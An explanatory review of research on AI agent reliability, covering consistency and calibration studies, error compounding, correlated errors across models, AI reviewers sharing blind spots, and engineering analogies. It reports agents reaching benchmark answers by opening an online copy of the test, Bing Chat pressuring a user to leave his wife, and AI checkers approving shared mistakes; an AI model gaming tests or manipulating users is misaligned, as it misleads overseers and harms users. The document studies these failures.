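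### Fifteen models, five attempts at every task

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) measured these properties in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The Princeton team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that market pressure would often be enough to make companies control AI errors.

The team used two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90 percent of them right. The second, from a benchmark called τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

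Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team also had a language model rewrite the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. The team changed date formats and the names of data fields, and injected faults such as timeouts into the agents' tool calls with a probability of 0.2. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Nobody attacked the agents, so the study fits DeepMind's category of mistakes well.

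| Dimension | What it measures | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task reach the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost | The agent grants a refund in three runs and refuses it in two |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, changed formats and reworded instructions | The agent books the wrong day because a customer wrote "Friday AM" |
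| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent is 90 percent confident but right only 55 percent of the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violation is | The agent refunds more than the customer paid |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an "overall reliability" score, using "reliability" to mean more than dependable performance under expected conditions. They report safety separately because an average would hide rare, severe failures.

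For a task on which the agent succeeds with frequency p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If p = 0.5, the score is 0. If p = 0.9, it is (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, so failing one time in ten lowers the score by more than a third.

The measure can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. Suppose agents A and B both succeed 60 percent of the time. A always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so it scores 1. B has a 60 percent chance on every task, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. An engineer can avoid giving A the 40 tasks it can't do, but can't do the same for B because it could fail on any task.

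### Accuracy improved much faster than reliability

Two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in overall reliability. The gains in reliability were moderate in the airline simulation and close to nothing on GAIA. On GAIA, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its scores. The scores of the least and most accurate agents show how uneven the progress is:

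| Measure (1 is best) | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Match between average confidence and average success | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low in every model. Even a score of 0.85 can mean that an agent's results were perfectly repeatable on 85 percent of tasks and a coin flip on the rest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always choose the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

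The slow progress is partly due to how the score works. The least accurate agent scores high on consistency because it fails so consistently. Most models also scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults, which leaves little room for improvement. The robustness test was fairly mild, since up to three retries clear about nine in ten faults in the study, and a lasting fault affects only about 2 percent of tool calls.

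The share of tasks with no rule broken matters more to DeepMind's argument than the overall score does. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks and the most accurate in about one in a hundred, as Shah and colleagues would predict. But the more accurate agents' violations were not clearly milder. On the tracker's severity score, where 1 is harmless, the six most accurate agents range from 0.45 to 0.88 and the six least accurate from 0.40 to 0.73. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks.

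Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The team ran each benchmark with a single agent framework, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another framework might give different results. An AI judge, GPT-4o, decided whether an agent had broken a rule. The judge can be wrong, and it is older than most of the models it judged.

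The team corrected two problems in the study. An early version of the consistency formula gave a task 0 unless all five runs agreed, which made agents look more erratic than they were. Some agents could also reach the GAIA answers, for instance by opening a copy of the test online, so the team blocked those routes. The main finding held after both corrections.

None of this measures severe harm, since the worst outcome in the airline simulation is a wrong refund or a leak of personal data. Even if one model committed no violations in all 130 of its airline runs, the 3/n rule would only put its violation rate below about 2.3 percent, and those runs repeat the same 26 tasks. The study can test whether the causes of errors fade as models improve, and some fade much faster than others.

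Someone on DeepMind's side could reply that reliability will improve without separate work, because a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true of a perfect model, but they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep setting harder ones. Until models are perfect, two equally accurate agents can differ as much as A and B do.

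### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent that works for hours takes many steps, and a single bad one can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, the probability that 100 steps all succeed is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

An agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step finishes a 100-step task without an error only about 37 percent of the time. To finish 99 percent of such tasks without an error, it would need to be right about 99.99 percent of the time at each step.

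This calculation assumes that nobody corrects any errors. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten before they do damage, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. A tenfold cut in the error rate would have the same effect. But noticing an error helps only if the agent can undo it, which is why a wrong draft matters much less than a deleted volume.

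The assumption that errors are independent also matters. If the same 1 percent of bad steps all fell in one task out of every hundred, the other 99 tasks would have no bad steps. Clustered errors affect fewer tasks and are easier to find.

The arithmetic also shows that people can cancel out the benefit of a better model by giving it longer tasks. If the error rate falls from 1 percent per step to 0.1 percent, but people assign tasks of 1,000 steps instead of 100, the chance of a flawless run is still about 37 percent. A company that gives a more capable agent longer work and wider permissions may have as many accidents as before, and the accidents may be larger.

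Good measurements of this are scarce. Rabanser and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test tasks lasting minutes, and they leave the build-up of errors over longer sessions to future work. They give an early example from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in 2023 became argumentative in long conversations, kept making false claims after users corrected it, and in one case tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length, which is a crude but familiar kind of safety engineering.

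### Errors without signs of doubt

Many safeguards against human error depend on knowing when people are likely to go wrong. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

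Schneier and Sanders argue that human errors cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, become more common with tiredness or distraction, and tend to come with signs of doubt. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know". Schneier and Sanders write that language models make errors scattered across subjects and are just as confident when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to state that cabbages eat goats. If so, a manager can't make an AI safe by limiting it to subjects it knows, and a reviewer can't rely on signs of doubt to find its mistakes.

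In one such case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The answer gave no sign of doubt, so he bought a full-price ticket to a family funeral. A Canadian tribunal later ordered the airline to pay him damages.

The Princeton results make the claim about confidence partly out of date. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. Early models in the study were often badly overconfident, but recent ones, especially Anthropic's, are much better calibrated. GAIA also gives some evidence against the claim that errors are scattered, since every model did worse on the harder questions, as people would.

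But an agent can be well calibrated and still give no warning of its mistakes. If it succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and reports 70 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for the tasks it got wrong as for the ones it got right. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Assigning confidence at random would give a score of about 0.5.

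Discrimination, or how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes, has improved in the airline tasks but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. On the Princeton tracker, the most accurate agent scores 0.54, hardly better than guessing, although the agent with the best overall reliability scores 0.75. When discrimination is good, a company can catch most of an agent's errors by sending the least certain fifth of its work to a human reviewer, but with a score of 0.54 the reviewer has to check nearly everything.

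The team asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished, which is useful for a report but too late for an irreversible command. An agent that guards a live database would have to report any low confidence before it acts.

Schneier and Sanders think human safeguards can help against AI errors. They say that making a model double-check its work helps to an extent, and that some of its oddities are more human than they look. People, for instance, also give different answers when a pollster rewords a question. Schneier and Sanders suggest training models to make more human-like errors and inventing safeguards that suit machines. One is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, since a machine won't get annoyed.

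### Random errors and systematic ones

Repeating a question removes an error only if the error changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured how often that is the case. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right setting for a heater is 20 degrees. One agent always chooses 23, so its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. Another chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Both have an expected squared error of 9. Averaging nine independent choices would cut the second agent's error to 1 but leave the first agent's unchanged.

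Hägele and colleagues call the fraction of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. In most tests they took at least 30 samples per question. They also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

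In every setting, models made more incoherent errors when they worked for longer. This was also true when a model reasoned for longer than its median time on the same question, although its accuracy barely changed. The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors became somewhat more incoherent, but that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

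Hägele and colleagues drew 320 answers from o4-mini for each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change. They caution that averaging is often impractical for agents, because nobody can reset the world after each attempt. An agent could still draft its next action several times and go ahead only when the drafts agree, but this would take several times the compute.

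They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If they are right, accidents are a larger share of the problem than DeepMind's plan implies, but the result drew strong objections.

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models became more coherent or stayed the same. RobertM also objected to measuring incoherence as a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost wholly incoherent, yet it would hardly ever be wrong, so the ratio is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal.

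The last objection matters most for DeepMind's categories. The imaginary grid agent with no record of the worn power line would overload it on every run. That error is all bias, but it counts as a mistake in DeepMind's scheme. Variance and bias therefore can't be used to measure mistakes and misalignment, respectively.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, which may lead to only one or two. The spread in answers would then come from the questions, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that "incoherence" covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

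The research team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had misled readers and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for a hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He said the link between task length and incoherent errors was extremely robust, while the effect of model size was complex. In response to the example of the tiny bias, he argued that if a model's errors are mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues will differ between copies and from moment to moment.

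That reply also bears on severe harm from mistakes. Suppose a thousand copies of an agent each have a 1 percent chance of a bad error on a given day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies fail each day, and hundreds almost never fail together. If the errors come from a shared bias, all thousand may fail on the same day. Random errors therefore mostly cause frequent, small harm, which engineers can reduce with repetition and checks. They could cause severe harm in an extreme-stakes setting, where one wrong action is enough. Elsewhere, shared errors are the larger danger, as in Waymo's stalled fleet, and averaging over copies can't remove them.

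### What a claim of reliability requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats unreliability and loss of control as separate risks. Some failures, such as invented facts, have become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But no combination of current methods eliminates failures, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and agents add to the risk because people have less chance to step in before harm occurs.

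The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives reasons to doubt that people will reliably catch and correct AI mistakes. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of working with it. A more accurate model could make both problems worse, since reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them.

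Reliability engineers hold systems to a stricter standard than good average performance. They define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why nobody can yet calculate this probability for a general-purpose agent. It isn't clear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. The range of tasks is also open-ended, and the tools and data around the agent keep changing. They offer their scores as a first step, and point out that software engineers also counted defects before they had a formal theory.

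Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the established methods carry over to AI. They supplement the usual steps of safety engineering by testing systems under exaggerated stress and tracking whether each fix lowers the failure rate. Engineers would have to reinterpret some terms. "Stress" could mean reworded questions or corrupted data, "repair" could mean retraining, and time at risk could be measured in tool calls or hours of work. Without that measurement, engineers can learn causes from a list of incidents such as the deleted databases, but they can't calculate how often failures occur.

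Their standard also covers how the system reached its answer, so a correct answer based on invalid reasoning counts as a failure. The system succeeds if it detects a gap in its evidence and refers the question to a human. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. As with the Mars Polar Lander, no single component appears to have failed. A more capable language model might not prevent the mistake unless it checked the procedure's date.

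Pan and colleagues therefore support DeepMind's premise that familiar practice can be adapted to AI mistakes, but they say new measurements and safeguards are urgently needed. In their view, evidence of reliability covers only the configuration that engineers tested, so a company has to retest whatever a change affects. Similarly, the count of Waymo's miles strictly speaking starts again with every update. If a system rewrites itself, they would treat every update it keeps as a repair that must be retested, with independent checks and human approval for the important ones.

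## Different models making the same mistakes

Independent checks are valuable because the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual failure rates. Suppose three checkers examine every action an AI agent proposes, and each misses 1 percent of the harmful ones. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given harmful action is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

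Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as an error in a manual that all three learned from. A tenth of 1 percent is one in a thousand, so about one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. That is a thousand times worse than the multiplication promised, although each checker is exactly as good as before. Adding more of them hardly helps:

| Number of checkers | All miss, if misses are independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
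| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Reliability engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. Testing one checker at a time can't reveal it.

Checkers can also fail together without sharing a part or a manual, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two checkers misses 10 percent of the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each then misses 1 percent overall. Both miss 1 percent of the hard cases, which is one case in 1,000 overall, ten times what multiplying their overall rates predicts. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general rule, which goes back to a model by Eckhardt and Lee:

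chance that both fail = (average failure rate of A × average failure rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive when A and B tend to fail on the same cases. In the example it is 0.0009, nine times the product of the two averages.

AI systems can end up making the same mistakes in three ways. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, which all have the same faults. Different companies' models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text with similar methods, and sometimes built from the same base model. An AI may also have the same blind spots as the AI it is supposed to check.

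### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. This works well if the programs fail independently.

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

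Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Based on the study's figures, independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Several students made the same subtle errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these errors, and the shared faults they analysed appeared at both universities.

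Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated it. They had concluded only that the method might still work, but that its reliability could be lower than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined 23 models, running in five agent tools, with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs also passed all of the next million tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected.

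That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times in 1986. The excess was larger within each programming language. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, for example, about 5 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, and there were 419. The 21 programs that ever failed form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

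The main cause was a geometry error. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is far bigger than the smallest circle that covers it. Agents from several companies made this error in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, taking the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell by a factor of three, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. If three programs each failed independently at the average rate, the majority would be wrong less than once in the million tests (a probability of about 3 × 0.000387² per test), which would cut failures by a factor of several hundred.

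Much of the benefit came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. No trio failed more than 419 times. Voting removed the unusual faults but left the shared fault. Ron and colleagues still call their result the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Their claim is reasonable for an engineer who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one, though the study covers only one specification.

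Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They excluded programs that failed three basic tests and checked which of the rest failed on the same inputs. Average reliability was 88 percent for one program and 91 percent for a majority vote of five. That gain was 44 percent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. For five programs from the same model, the figure was only 24 percent.

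Running one model several times gives much less protection than running several different models. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference, and changing the programming language helped only a little. But no group of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 97 percent, while one of its members, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, reached 98 percent alone.

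The contest programs failed together even more often on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Redundancy was therefore weakest in unusual conditions, where engineers have the least experience and most need a backup. Although a failed contest program harms nobody, this result is relevant to systems whose failures could cause more harm.

### Why different companies' models err alike

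In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked among the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a harder test, mostly with ten options, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

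Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. In the oddest case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced a link between the two.

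Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will often agree simply because both are usually right. If they are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of questions. A simple form of the measure takes the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most there could be:

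similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues used a version that also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in the same group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

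This makes DeepMind's first remedy, more capable AI, less effective but still useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three checkers improves from missing 10 percent of harmful actions to missing 1 percent, while the share of misses with a cause common to all three rises from a tenth to a half. The share of harmful actions that all three miss then falls from about 1.1 percent to about 0.5 percent. Joint failures roughly halve, even though each checker misses only a tenth as many harmful actions as before.

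The trend may not hold for every task. Nogueira and colleagues found that programs written by stronger models failed in less similar ways, apparently because those models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. Faulty tests could also explain part of the trend. The question set behind Kim's 60 percent has some wrong answer keys, and when two models both give the true answer to such a question, they are counted as making the same mistake. More accurate models make fewer real errors, so bad keys account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

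Models from different companies also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. At that level, averaging three equally good forecasts cuts the variance of the error by about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and Spiro cites a usual correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them.

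Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT came out, and found none. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so the result is weak evidence that the errors didn't spread.

Shared training data can explain why separately built models have the same blind spots. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyse models that learn to sort cases into two classes. Suppose a rare type of case makes up a fraction p of the world. A random training set of n examples contains none of them with probability

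(1 − p)^n

If a rare case occurs once in every 10,000 examples on average, a training set of 10,000 examples has about a 37 percent chance of not including it. If the case is missing, every model trained on that set may get it wrong, however accurate the model is otherwise, because nothing in the data distinguishes that case from the rest. Three separately collected sets of the same size would all lack it only about 5 percent of the time. A single shared set would need about 69,000 examples to bring the chance of missing it below one in a thousand.

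Cohen and colleagues distinguish errors caused by missing training examples from errors caused by randomness in the training procedure. Training again on the same data can correct the second kind, but it can't supply a missing example. Language models learn in a more complicated way, but their makers all draw heavily on the public web, so its gaps and errors are likely to affect all of the models.

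### When one AI checks another

Companies that run thousands of agents often have a second AI review the agents' work, as Anthropic did with its test transcripts. If the reviewer is wrong about the same thing as the agent, it will approve the agent's mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same error. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong.

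Goel and colleagues had nine AI models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gave the smaller Qwen2.5-7B a score of 71 percent and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67 percent, although the Llama model had been right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 percent, compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model). The link between similarity and scores is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues say that proving a cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

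Buying the reviewer from another company is the obvious precaution. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share, and a change of vendor deals with few of them:

| What two systems may share | Does a different vendor remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| Training data | Usually not |
| A base model, or a "teacher" model whose outputs both learned from | In part |
| The training procedure | Yes |
| Tools, instructions and the documents they look up | No |
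| The method of checking (a trained model, fixed rules or a proof) | No |
| The standard that the check compares against | No |

Ghanem proposes measuring a checker's independence by dividing how often it misses the agent's own errors by how often it misses errors planted from another source. A reviewer that misses 20 percent of the agent's bugs but 5 percent of planted bugs has a ratio of 4, and a fully independent reviewer has a ratio of 1. Nobody has yet measured this ratio across a whole process in which related models write software, defend it and test it for weaknesses, so Ghanem only hypothesizes that they would fail together.

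Checks of a different kind are more promising. A program that searches code for a known type of fault, or a mathematical proof that a fault can't occur, doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of what is plausible. Ghanem argues that such tools restore independence for the faults they cover. They can't catch an error in the specification, just as a shield can't protect a power line whose recorded limit is wrong. A human reviewer is also a different kind of check, but a less independent one after reading the AI's verdict.

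### How much of the agreement is only difficulty

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to these findings, arguing that such estimates depend on what the analyst counts as independence. Nikhil Garg, who worked on this paper, also helped produce the findings in the study by Kim and colleagues.

Two students with no connection to each other can fail the same exam questions more often than their scores would suggest, because some questions are harder than others. In a 100-question exam, for example, both students might get all 50 easy questions right and have a 50 percent chance of getting each of the 50 hard ones right, independently of each other. Each scores about 75 percent. An analyst who knows only the scores expects them to be both right or both wrong on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 percent of the questions, but the average is 75 percent.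 The analyst also expects both to fail on 6.25 questions, but on average they both fail on 12.5.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two question sets from Kim and colleagues' study. They used a baseline from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty, and treated each answer option as a separate item so that the baseline also accounts for tempting wrong answers. Most estimates of excess agreement shrank, and some became slightly negative.

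Jo and colleagues then showed that the same baseline can also hide correlation when the models being compared are all alike, because the analyst has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost vanished, because any question that all of those models got wrong looked hard. When they added other companies' models, which could answer some of those questions, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the models in the first question set are nearly independent or so alike that the method fails, and they prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

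Kim's simulation of a job market has a similar difficulty. Each of twenty employers uses a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviews the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants get no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, if the employers rank at random. But competent human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable people, so how much of the 20 percent is due to similarity between the models depends on whether they are compared with random ranking or with human recruiters.

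The dispute matters less for safety than it first seems. The two students both fail on 12.5 questions whatever the reason, and an engineer who assumed 6.25 would have been wrong. Knight and Leveson wrote that in operation it matters that their programs fail on the same input, not why they do. The cause does affect the remedy. If models make the same errors because they learned from the same text, a model with different training would help, but if the cases are hard for every model, engineers need a different kind of check or more information.

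Choosing models that fail differently would be easier if engineers could predict which ones fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) tries to predict this by compressing the models' writing. A compression program shortens a file by exploiting repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the answers share patterns. Suppose one model's text compresses to 100 kilobytes and another's to 120. If the two texts together compress to 130 kilobytes, the distance between them is (130 − 100) / 120 = 0.25. If they compress to 180, the distance is 0.67.

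Tieman and Markou computed these distances for 38 models from their answers to 100 open-ended prompts, correcting for how often each character appeared. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions. Pairs of models that were further apart shared fewer errors on all ten sets, after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average association was −0.216, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Similarity of meaning alone barely predicted shared errors.

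Their baseline allows for the tempting wrong answers to each question, which answers part of the objection from Jo and colleagues. It still uses each model's overall error rate to calculate how often two models should both be wrong, so some questions being harder than others could explain some of the remaining agreement. An association of 0.2 might help someone choose between two candidate reviewers, but it is far too weak to show that either is independent.

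### From a shared error to severe harm

None of these experiments measured severe harm. The failures were wrong exam answers, faulty contest programs and missed launch decisions in a simulated missile system. The experiments show that shared mistakes are common, and such mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for a disaster.

A shared error can do great damage through many small failures only if the systems that share it are used in many places, something triggers it everywhere at about the same time, and nothing outside the AI systems can stop it. To see why the timing matters, suppose 365 plants use the same faulty controller, and the input that triggers the fault reaches each plant on one random day a year. About one plant fails per day, and after the first few accidents people can switch off the rest. If the trigger is a particular date, all 365 fail together. The power cut that stalled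 Waymo's cars was similar, because it affected many cars at once.

In the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, many automated systems reacted to a common trigger. A large fund used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the sale took about 20 minutes. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. Many other firms' programs stopped trading because prices were moving so violently, and buyers disappeared.

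The SEC, the American securities regulator, told Congress that the Dow Jones index lost about 5.5 percent in five minutes. At 2:47 p.m. the index was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide trading halt under the rules at the time.

A simpler safeguard had already worked in the futures market. At 2:45:28, after prices dropped sharply within about half a second, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, according to testimony by its chairman, Duffy (2010). CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return and led to the recovery. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. The wider share market, which had no such pause, kept falling for another minute or more, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Most prices recovered within about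 half an hour.

Regulators afterwards introduced trading pauses for individual shares and lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. Falls of that size halted trading on four days in March 2020.

The crash is an imperfect model for AI mistakes. The algorithms were simple and did what their owners told them to do, and DeepMind would probably class the event as a structural risk because no single system caused it. Still, it shows that a very simple safeguard can stop a failure involving many automated systems. The five-second pause worked even though nobody knew what had gone wrong. But trading can stop for a while without much damage, and exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades afterwards. Other industries may lack these advantages. Even without the pause, a few bad hours on the stock market would have fallen far short of severe harm.

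Shared blind spots between an agent and its checkers are a more direct danger because they can cause harm without thousands of copies or a common trigger. When the stakes are extreme, one wrong action that every checker approves could cause a disaster.

Supporters of DeepMind's view can reply that engineers already have a method for this in common-cause analysis. Knight and Leveson pointed out in 1986 that hardware designers didn't trust simple redundancy. They cited an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. Designers look for whatever the backups share, estimate how often it will make them all fail, and change the design. A company applying this method to AI would ask what its agent and reviewers have in common, measure how often they fail together, and replace one of the reviewers with a different kind of check.

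The method therefore covers the problem, but engineers lack much of what they need to apply it. Model makers seldom publish their training data, so a customer can't list what two models share. A measured beta factor may also be out of date after the next release. Existing standards don't solve this. Ghanem notes that under a leading standard for verifying software, a checking organisation is independent if it has separate technical staff, management and money. Two organisations that license the same model can meet that definition and still miss the same errors.

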